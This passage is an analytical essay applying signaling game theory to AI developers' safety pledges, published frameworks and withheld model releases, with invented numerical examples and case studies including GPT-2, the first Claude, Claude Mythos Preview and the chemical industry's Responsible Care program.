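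Under tying hands, *m* is a penalty that A bears only if it promises restraint and then exploits its advantage. An aggressive A gets *VD* − *m* if it breaks its promise and 0 if it keeps it.

Patell and Guest prove by contradiction that this promise cannot separate the types. Suppose only a restrained A made it. State B would then hold off when it heard the promise and attack when it did not, so an aggressive A that stayed silent would get −*c*. If the aggressive A made the promise instead, B would hold off, and A could later choose the better of *VD* − *m* and 0, which is at least 0 and therefore more than −*c*. The aggressive A would therefore make the promise too, which contradicts the assumption.

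Suppose, with invented numbers, that *VD* is 100 and *c* is 20. If the penalty is 60, an aggressive A makes the promise, breaks it and nets 40. If the penalty is 150, it makes the promise, keeps it and gets 0. Staying silent would lead to an attack and a loss of 20. A heavier penalty can therefore make an aggressive state keep its promise, but it can't deter the state from making one.

That can be enough to keep the peace. When *m* is at least *VD*, neither type has a reason to exploit its advantage, so B can safely hold off. Patell and Guest show that a pooling equilibrium in which both types promise restraint and keep the promise exists only under this condition. Because both types behave the same way, B learns nothing about which type it faces.

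War can still be avoided when penalties are smaller, because B may already think that A is probably restrained. If exploitation would cost B 200 and a war would cost it 20, B prefers not to fight as long as it thinks the probability of exploitation is below 10%. This is partly why Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when the adversary is uncertain than when it is convinced of the worst.

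This result differs from Fearon's because the promise requires something different. His leaders promise to fight if challenged, which a leader without much resolve would hate to do. In the game about restraint, keeping the promise means leaving B alone. An aggressive state would rather not do that, but it still does better by leaving B alone than it would if B had attacked.

### Why payments fail and deposits might help

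If A pays a sunk cost instead, the situation is the same as with the two developers with unequal prizes. A restrained state would pay up to *c* to avoid an attack, or 20 with the invented numbers. An aggressive state would pay up to *VD* + *c*, or 120, because it avoids the attack and then exploits its advantage. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state is too large for the restrained one. The payment does not bind A either, because the money is gone whether or not A later exploits its advantage. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because A pays them later but still pays them however it behaves.

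A reducible cost is a deposit that A recovers unless it exploits its advantage. In the model, a deposit of at least *VD* can restrain both types, as can a sufficiently large penalty. Without a further assumption, the deposit does not reveal which type A is, because an aggressive state can pay it, behave well and take the money back.

The deposit adds a more dependable penalty. A broken promise damages a leader at home only if voters object, and they might not object to deceiving a foreign adversary. Other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become so dominant. A third party that already holds the deposit can keep it even if voters don't object and other countries have no leverage left.

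Patell and Guest see three problems with such an escrow. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, A can wait until then and attack the next day. The deposit may have to be larger than any government would accept. And a state with overwhelming power might take it back by force. One arrangement they consider would house many of A's AI chips in a foreign country. A could use the chips remotely as long as it behaved, and the host could seize or destroy them if A did not.

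The power shift problem, as Patell and Guest call it, applies to all these methods. A signal sent today has to reassure others about a future in which the sender is much more powerful. How a state behaves while others can restrain it may be a poor guide to how it will behave when they can't, and a deposit that seems enormous now may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

They also consider making exploitation impossible instead of expensive, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. State A might build AI systems that refuse to help subjugate other countries, no matter who gives the order. But State B would need to know that the systems it could inspect really would refuse, and that A had no others hidden.

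One changed assumption does restore separation when A ties its hands. Suppose an aggressive A loses *r* if it acquires its advantage and leaves it unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. A restrained A has no such worry. If the aggressive state makes the promise, it now ends up with either *VD* − *m* or −*r*. It will stay silent and accept an attack if neither is better than −*c*, which requires

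*m* ≥ *VD* + *c* and *r* ≥ *c*.

With the invented numbers, the penalty must be at least 120 and the loss from holding back at least 20. This means the aggressive state must find an early war no worse than keeping its word, which is a lot to assume about a government that faces a powerful rival. The same change allows a deposit to separate the types. Sunk and installment costs still fail to do so because they leave the aggressive state free to exploit its advantage.

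### What changes when the sender is a company

Patell and Guest wrote about governments. In a version of their game for an AI company, the attack becomes a regulator's decision to block the company's releases or inspect it closely, and exploitation becomes the company's decision to cut safety work once outsiders have stopped checking.

The argument about copying applies here too, since a careless developer that faces a crackdown will make any promise that is easy to make and keep. As before, a heavy penalty can bind every developer without revealing which ones are cautious. That might satisfy a regulator, which would get the conduct it wanted. It would help a rival or a recruit less, because they also need to guess what the company will do in situations the promise does not cover.

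The assumption that a promise is free to keep does not hold for AI developers. Keeping a pledge to pause costs a developer weeks of profit, and the loss is worse on balance for the careless type. This corresponds to *r* in the revised game, and it is much more plausible for a company than for a state. A careless developer could well prefer intrusive inspections to a pause that let its rivals overtake it.

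Such a pledge is informative only if the developer has a fair chance of having to honor it. Suppose that trust is worth 360 to both types, as in the earlier case, and that neither would break a pledge because the penalty is too heavy. Each could pledge to pause for ten weeks if its next model fails a certain test. The pause would cost the careless developer 900 and the careful one 400. If the model has a 10% chance of failing, the expected costs are only 90 and 40, so both will make the pledge. The chance must be at least 40% to put off the careless developer, but above 90% the careful developer would refuse too. A pledge to stop in circumstances that everyone considers unlikely is therefore close to cheap talk, however severe the penalty. A company that designs its own test also has some control over how likely its model is to fail.

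Companies can also still be punished. Courts can enforce contracts, shareholders can sell or sue, and governments can shut products down. thezvi reported in *AI #173* that the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. The administration said it did so because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The state in Patell and Guest's game might be too powerful for anyone to punish once it had won. No AI company has that much power, but one that acquired it would present the same problem.

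A government that can punish a company for breaking a safety promise may instead punish it for keeping one. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a June 5 national security directive told government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer that had promised such limits would have to break its promise or lose the contracts.

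Unequal prizes stopped delay from working as a signal, but outsiders can fix this if they can punish a developer for cutting its safety work. The careless developer gained its extra 540 by continuing to race after it had won their trust. Suppose that each developer must delay for four weeks and also deposit 540 with an independent trustee, who keeps the money if the developer later cuts its safety work. The careless developer then gains nothing by racing, and the delay costs it the remaining 360 of its prize. The careful developer gets its deposit back and ends up 200 ahead, less any lost interest. Only the careful developer now profits from delaying, so the delay separates the two types again.

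This depends heavily on how accurate the auditors are. If they detect only half of all violations, the deposit must double to 1,080 to have the same effect. If they also wrongly accuse a careful developer 10% of the time, the developer should expect to lose 108, which leaves it only 92 ahead. At a false accusation rate of about 19%, it would do better not to take part.

Bonds still face a milder form of the power shift problem, because a bond large enough today may be too small once racing becomes more profitable. Patell and Guest suggest that a state's deposit could increase as its economy grows. A company could deposit its own shares, which would tend to rise in value along with the profits it hoped to make by breaking its promise.

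## Cheap gestures that every developer makes

Most of what developers do to show caution costs far less than a long delay or a large deposit. A safety framework, a document that describes how a company will handle severe risks from its models, takes a few employees a few months to publish. Suppose publishing one costs a careful developer 10 and a careless one 20, because the careless one has less safety work to describe. Outsiders' certainty that a developer is careful is still worth 360, and their prior that it is careful is 50%.

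At first, only 40% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones publish a framework. Publishing one raises the probability that a developer is careful to 80%, while not publishing lowers it only to 40%. A developer that publishes therefore has a reputation 40 percentage points higher than one that doesn't, a gain worth 144, so those that haven't published have good reason to start.

Later, 98% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish. Publishing a framework raises the probability that a developer is careful only to 55%, but not publishing one lowers it to 9%. The gap has grown to 46 points, worth about 165, so the incentive to publish is stronger than before, even though a published framework is now almost worthless as evidence. Once every developer publishes, outsiders return to their prior, and each company keeps publishing because it would look careless without a framework.

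A pool like this is hard to break up. A careless developer spends 20 to keep a reputation worth 180, so it would stop publishing only if the prior fell below about 6%. Outsiders also have some reason to suspect a company that doesn't publish the document, since a careless developer saves twice as much as a careful one by leaving it out. Like Spence's employers, they can't test that suspicion while everyone publishes.

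Outsiders can learn something when a few companies abstain, but how much depends on how many careful companies also have a reason to abstain. If 10% of careful developers were too small to write a framework, rather than the 2% assumed above, the probability that a developer without one is careful would fall to 33% instead of 9%.

Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses visible gestures to appear safer than it is. The word implies dishonesty, but pooling, in which careful and careless companies make the same gesture, doesn't require any. Rosenstock warns against assuming that a misleading signal must be deliberate, because that turns any question about the signal's meaning into an accusation against the sender. The general charge of safety-washing is more defensible if it means that a gesture doesn't show how careful a company is, rather than that every company making it is careless.

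### When looking cautious is a skill

Companies differ in how cautious they are and in how good they are at looking cautious. One may have a large policy department, while another does careful work and describes it badly. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study senders who differ in both respects. A sender's natural action is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from its behavior, and its gaming ability is how easily it can go beyond that. Observers see only the final action, and as the reward for a high action rises, they learn more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

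The mathematics is simplest in a companion paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). A company's visible effort is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is its natural effort, *γ* is its gaming ability, *m* is the size of the stakes, and *β* is how much outsiders raise their estimate of its caution for each extra unit of effort. If *η* and *γ* vary equally across companies and are unrelated, caution accounts for a share 1/(1 + *m*²*β*²) of the variation in effort. Outsiders who understand this will set *β* equal to that share, since they should respond less to effort that tells them less. Solving for *β* gives the following results.

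| Stakes (*m*) | Variation due to caution | Variation due to gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |

Suppose one company is one unit more cautious than average and one unit worse at gaming, while another is one unit less cautious and one unit better at gaming. When the stakes are 1, the more cautious company makes the greater visible effort. When the stakes are 2, both make the same visible effort. When the stakes are 10, the less cautious company makes two units more, so an outsider who judged caution by visible effort would rank the companies in the wrong order.

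When a larger prize weakened delay as a signal, outsiders could ask for a longer delay. Here, higher stakes make the signal less informative because companies that are better at gaming it exaggerate more. If all companies were equally good at gaming it, they would exaggerate by the same amount, and outsiders could subtract that amount.

A signal can become less informative to its existing audience when a new audience starts to reward it. If investors started to reward impressive frameworks, companies would put more effort into them, and regulators who already read them would learn less.

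Frankel and Kartik propose that observers commit to responding less than the evidence warrants. With stakes of 1, lowering *β* from 0.68 to its best value of 0.59 reduces the average squared error in outsiders' estimates from about 0.32 to 0.29. But companies then exaggerate less, so their effort deserves a weight of about 0.74, and the commitment is hard to keep because observers are tempted to give it that weight. An observer who competes with others, such as an investor, would also lose out by holding back alone.

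### When AI does the writing

In Vaccari's model of job applications, the employer can't see which applicants paid for AI help. AI saves weak applicants more work per unit of application quality, so they start using it at a lower level of quality than strong applicants do.

In an invented example, each unit of quality costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 8 when they write by hand, and being recognized as strong is worth 35. An application of quality 3.5 is enough to separate them, because it would cost the weak applicant 35, as much as the recognition is worth. An AI tool then becomes available for a subscription of 24. It lowers the cost of each unit, including the work of editing, to 2 for the weak applicant and 1 for the strong one. The weak applicant subscribes once quality reaches 3, and the strong one only at about 3.4.

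If everyone submits an application of quality 3, a strong applicant will find it hard to stand out. Improving the application to 5 would cost a weak applicant an extra 4 and a strong one an extra 5, so the employer has no reason to take the improvement as a sign of strength. The improvement costs a strong applicant less than a weak one only above quality 6, so to be recognized, a strong applicant must more than double the application's quality, at a total cost of over 30.

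Whether that is worthwhile depends on the share of applicants who are strong. If 90% are strong, the shared application is worth 31.5. It costs strong applicants 24, so they gain 7.5. They would gain less than 5 by proving their strength, so they stay in the pool. If only 75% are strong, the shared application would be worth about 26 if everyone submitted it, which is less than the 30 it costs a weak applicant. Half of the weak applicants therefore submit a basic application instead, which identifies them as weak. The employer can then be 86% confident that any remaining applicant is strong, which makes the shared application worth exactly 30.

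Strong applicants can also offer what Vaccari calls hard evidence, such as a supervised work trial, where AI helps imitators less. If the employer can examine enough of it, hard evidence alone separates strong applicants from weaker ones. A smaller increase in the employer's capacity to examine it might end complete pooling but leave partial pooling. It could even reduce the information the employer gets, because the AI provider may respond by redesigning its product for weaker applicants.

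Vaccari's paper does not discuss safety frameworks, so applying it to them is an inference. A developer with few safety staff might save more work by having a model draft its framework than one whose staff have already worked out the tests and thresholds. In that case AI would raise the standard of frameworks without making them better evidence of caution, and careful developers would need hard evidence, such as tests that outsiders run. The comparison fails where a framework makes specific promises, because AI can make a promise to pause easier to write without making the pause itself any easier.

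### Scoring the pledges

In July 2024, Apple became the 16th company to sign the White House commitments. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

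Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. All of them also belonged to an information-sharing forum, because they had joined the same government-run consortium. Labeling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produced either.

The items that almost everyone missed required more of companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government and had tested their models for all the risks that the commitments listed. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology. On securing model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds.) The scores measure public evidence, not conduct,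 so some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

The scores varied much more than the signatures did, but they may not track caution. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The six include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have plenty of people to write and publish documents. A scoring system that rewards published evidence also rewards having the staff to produce it, which is the problem Frankel and Kartik describe.

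At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 resulting frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, so low scores alone don't show bad faith. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

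Most of the frameworks cover similar risks, typically two to four kinds such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and have similar gaps. No company scored above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider", so an outsider can't predict what they would do.

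Six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul didn't publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A broken promise is some evidence against them, but outsiders should be careful with it. The White House study credited only Inflection and Google with empowering their trust and safety teams. Alibaba and DeepSeek had no framework either, but they hadn't promised one.

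### The chemical industry's pledge

Researchers have much better data on a pledge that American chemical companies made in 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry had fallen by about half, and the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the program's first decade the association didn't expel any of them for falling short.

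King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the program against emissions data that factories had to report to the US government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and industry.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. So were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the program did harm,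 and more confident that it had not made members improve faster. They also acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The reductions sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the public took the lack of a pledge as a bad sign, even though the companies without one were, on average, cleaner for their line of business.

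A shared pledge can also deprive outsiders of information. King and Lenox argue that companies left to themselves would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders tell them apart. A common code acts as a "smoke screen" because it makes them look alike. The White House commitments may have had a similar effect, since the companies signed much the same text instead of each deciding what to offer.

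As a remedy, King and Lenox proposed giving well-informed outsiders the power to punish. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's safety body, which had twice given its assessments to the federal regulator. The regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

In 2002 the chemical industry's defenders pointed to a new management system and a security program with third-party verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, the industry's Responsible Care program required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna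 and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they give little support to the idea that audits can fix a weak pledge. One likely reason is that the original codes required procedures rather than results. Certifiers who took the same approach could confirm that a plant had a waste-reduction program without checking how much waste it had eliminated. An audit of an AI developer's compliance with its own framework would have the same weakness if the framework required little.

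The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still presents both audits and results as evidence. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 member facilities and a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. These figures cover only the association's members, so they can't show whether members did better than other companies.

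### Pledges as a standard for later

Even if a pledge reveals nothing when a company makes it, it can give outsiders a standard for judging the company later. Elon Musk's company xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, so Stelling and colleagues could point out that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They also noted that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

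A California statute, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This makes the promises in a framework somewhat binding, but how binding is uncertain, because the maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue and the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly violate its framework by not pausing.

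The wording of a pledge can be more informative than its existence. A careless company that expected to have to honor its pledge would rather not write "will pause" where its rivals write "may consider pausing." Wang and her colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely what companies must do and what evidence would show that they have done it. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing. Such a report would be most useful if it distinguished new measures from those the company would have taken anyway.

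Comparing frameworks also makes omissions easier to judge, because once one company has adopted a provision, its rivals have a harder time arguing that it is impractical. Of the 12 companies, only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to an executive risk officer, and eight didn't mention one at all. Some of the eight may have such an officer and could correct the record by adding a paragraph. But if all eight added one, outsiders could no longer use it to tell the companies apart and would have to ask what power each officer had to stop a release.

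## Delayed and withheld releases

A company that holds back a finished model gives up far more than one that publishes a safety framework. It loses sales, often when its lead is worth most, and some customers it would have won settle on a rival's product. It learns less about how people use and misuse the model. Another company may get the credit for being first.

When a company withholds a model, outsiders know the reason it gives, but not whether the model was ready, whether the company had enough computers to run it for the public, or how much its own staff use it. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. The company said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and it didn't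 describe keeping this model internal as restraint. An unreleased model by itself is therefore not evidence of caution, and holding one back need not slow a company's research.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest, about twelve times the size of the first, in November.

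OpenAI used the time to study the risks with four outside research groups. One examined how easily generated text could fool people, and another examined how terrorists might use it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the process, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) found little sign of misuse. People on the forums they monitored had discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning had apparently led some people to consider misusing the model.

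OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was weak evidence of what it would do when money was at stake. It gave the model away, so it lost no sales by waiting, and a careless laboratory could have waited the same nine months just as easily. OpenAI also could not keep the technology to itself. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

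thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the worry reasonable at the time. A false alarm doesn't make the delay insincere, since a signal depends on what the sender believed when it acted. The episode had more influence as a precedent. Several other groups took similar precautions with their language models that year, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release as an established method, though a fragile one. When Stability AI tried it with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model's weights leaked after 12 days.

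### The first Claude

Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in early 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

In their brief for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued that by waiting until a rival had released something similar, Anthropic had shown it would rather lose future revenue than push other companies into cutting corners. They added that its aim was to promote better norms in the industry, not to win the money back through a larger market share. Outsiders can at least estimate the lost revenue, but the claim about motive assumes what the signal is supposed to establish.

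Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when her brief compared OpenAI unfavorably with its closest rival, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly objected. ConstableJelly (2023), commenting on a press account of the clash, thought the account misrepresented the brief, which Toner had written as a researcher to help policymakers judge intentions, not to tell companies how to behave. The board dismissed Altman in late 2023 and reinstated him within days. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she described a pattern of Altman misleading the board, allegedly including misleading another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. The brief was one of several sources of conflict. Altman's reaction suggests that a reputation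 for caution was worth something to OpenAI, but few chief executives would welcome public criticism from one of their directors on any subject.

According to NDTV, Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" in February 2026 and thought that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He estimated that the world had gained a few months in return.

A Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah casts doubt on whether Anthropic delayed the race by withholding its model. People at OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot out as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If this account is right, Anthropic's unreleased model helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid.

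The cost is also less impressive than it looks in retrospect, because it should be judged by what Anthropic expected to give up. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, but probably nobody at Anthropic expected a chatbot to be worth that much when they decided to wait. OpenAI, which the brief treats as the less cautious company, was itself holding back similar work for most of 2022. Until November, an outsider who knew about both projects would have had trouble using them to tell which company was more careful. In any case, outsiders learned of Anthropic's decision only later, when Anthropic disclosed it.

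### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic publicly announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It added about 150 more in early June, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) explains that this was a version of Mythos with safeguards that pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

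Ordinary customers therefore waited nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, so the company benefited from the model for 15 weeks before the public did. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. This makes the decision more informative than compliance would have been, but it also means that Anthropic could have reversed it at any time.

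The danger seems to have been real. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times. The maintainers have fixed both. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the details, so that outsiders could later confirm what it knew in April without the codes revealing anything to attackers. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a business analysis with no stake in defending the company, accepts that the cautious rollout was justified. The timing also fits, since Anthropic said in April that better safeguards had to come first and Fable 5 arrived with them, although a user published an alleged way around them the next day.

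Even a careless company might hesitate to sell the public a tool for breaking into its largest customers' systems. Withholding a model would be better evidence of caution if the likely victims were people who couldn't make the company pay for the damage.

A second explanation is that Anthropic couldn't have offered Mythos to the public anyway. In Nolan's (2026) *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity startup, shared Anthropic's concerns but said the company probably lacked the computers to run Mythos at scale. According to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told its investors much the same, though as a competitor it had an interest in saying so. Early estimates put the price of Mythos at roughly five times that of Opus. In *Claude Fable 5 and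 Mythos 5*, thezvi found even the public version slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8.

A shortage of computing capacity alone would not explain why Anthropic restricted partners to cybersecurity work. A company short of capacity can raise its price or ration access, and has no reason to care what customers do with their share. Dated records would be a better test. The shortage would look like the real constraint if Anthropic acquired a large amount of capacity just before June 9 and its safeguards had been ready for weeks, but not if it had had the capacity since April.

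Anthropic may also have wanted to sell an expensive product to a few large customers. Several launch partners are among the richest companies in the world, and after their free credits ran out they would pay $25 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $125 per million of output. But Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers are unlikely to become big customers. The donations are much smaller than the credits, but they are better evidence against a commercial motive because credits cost a company less than their face value and can work like free samples.

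To judge the commercial explanation, an outsider would want to know which companies Anthropic turned away. The explanation would be weaker if Anthropic had refused rich companies with no critical software to protect, and stronger if it had refused poor companies that did have such software. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with looser safeguards for those who qualify. This looks like a lasting line of business, though a careful company might well offer the same thing.

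Besides dangerous requests, Fable 5's safeguards covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. This safeguard does look commercial. It may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors. At first, users whose requests set it off got answers from the weaker model without being told. Anthropic apologized after AI researchers objected, and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

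Publicity is another possible motive for the restricted release. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the release was a responsible safety measure and also "pretty great brand-building", because it appealed to the executives who buy security products. Eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares. But the company could hardly have kept quiet about Mythos, because journalists had already found draft blog posts about the model in a publicly accessible data store.

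A company that mainly wanted attention would presumably prefer alarming claims that nobody could check, so the flaws Anthropic has published, which others can check, are evidence that attention was not its main aim. The State of AI argues that warnings about danger have long been easy for Anthropic to make and commercially useful, whereas a company is legally liable for the risks it describes in a share prospectus. This suggests a second test, since a danger that appeared in press releases but not in the prospectus would probably be advertising.

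### When a warning is also an advertisement

An AI company that says its new model is too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is unusually powerful, because the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it useful. A model that can find flaws in any operating system, for example, is probably an excellent programmer. The company may therefore profit from the warning even if nobody thinks it any more careful. By contrast, few people would want a car that its maker had called too dangerous to sell.

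The attention that a withheld model attracts can tighten the imitation constraint. In the earlier example, a reputation for caution was worth 360 and each week of delay cost a careless developer a net 90, so a delay had to last at least four weeks to show that a developer was careful. Suppose that calling a model too dangerous to release also brings attention worth 180 more than an ordinary launch would. A careless developer would then gain 540 by copying, before subtracting the cost of the delay, so the delay must last at least six weeks.

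The other explanations for the Mythos decision weaken the signal further because, if they are true, the developer loses less profit for each week it waits. A developer that sells to a few large customers at a high price might recover half of the 100 in profit it would otherwise lose each week. A developer without enough computers to serve the public loses no profit by waiting.

| Situation | Careless developer's net weekly cost | Shortest delay that separates the types |
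|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 90 | 4 weeks |
| Warning brings attention worth 180 | 90 | 6 weeks |
| Same warning, and limited sales recover half the lost profit | 40 | 13.5 weeks |
| Same warning, and too few computers for a public release | Less than 0 | None while the shortage lasts |

The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about whether nine weeks was long enough for Mythos, but they illustrate why the explanations matter even to someone convinced that the danger was real. If Anthropic was short of computers, it could have been sincere without giving outsiders any reason to think so.

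Skepticism also deters imitation less than usual. A careless developer normally stops copying a signal once outsiders stop rewarding it. But a two-week delay costs this developer 180, exactly what the attention is worth, so any shorter delay is profitable even if everyone dismisses the safety explanation.

Withholding a model signals caution only if outsiders believe the model is powerful, and without access they lose the easiest way to check. A developer with a mediocre model could gain the most from withholding it, since customers who tried it would be disappointed. Developers can rule out this kind of bluff by publishing flaws their model found that other people can verify and fix, as Anthropic did. Such flaws are evidence of what the model can do, but much weaker evidence of the developer's caution.

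The attention can also be unwelcome. Three days after Fable 5's release, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw both it and Mythos 5. If developers come to expect this kind of response, careless developers will find it less attractive to call a model dangerous. If the warning lost a developer 180 instead of gaining it 180, a delay of only two weeks would separate the types in the example.

### Once everyone restricts access

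By late April 2026, TIME was describing restricted access as a trend. Its examples included Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for biology, according to CSET's notice of *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026). OpenAI was also reportedly planning a limited release for a cybersecurity product within days of Anthropic's announcement. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In at least one case the idea came from the government, which asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

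A limited release is now weaker evidence of a developer's caution than it was in April. Even a careless developer now has a tested way to restrict access, customers who are used to paying for restricted access, and a reason to worry about how the government would react to an unrestricted release. An unrestricted release of a model with similar abilities would be more informative, but it would not prove carelessness, because the developer may have better safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that the public was relying on a company "grading its own homework", but accepted that the safeguards might be sound.

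Companies still differ in how they decide when to end a restriction. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner argued about OpenAI's training pause in August that the point was to give a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not to set a fixed delay. A company could publish the standard in advance and let someone else judge whether the model meets it. It would then lose control of its release date, which a careless company would mind more than a careful one. In April Anthropic made a wider release conditional on better safeguards, but it decided for itself when they were good enough.

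Only a leading developer can offer this kind of evidence. Anthropic expected competitors to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Once one company sells such a model without restrictions, withholding similar models prevents little harm, so even a careful developer has little reason to continue. Amodei gave much the same reason for releasing the first Claude after ChatGPT. A developer that is always a few months behind may never have to choose between caution and keeping a lead, so outsiders can't learn from its releases what it would do if it had a lead.

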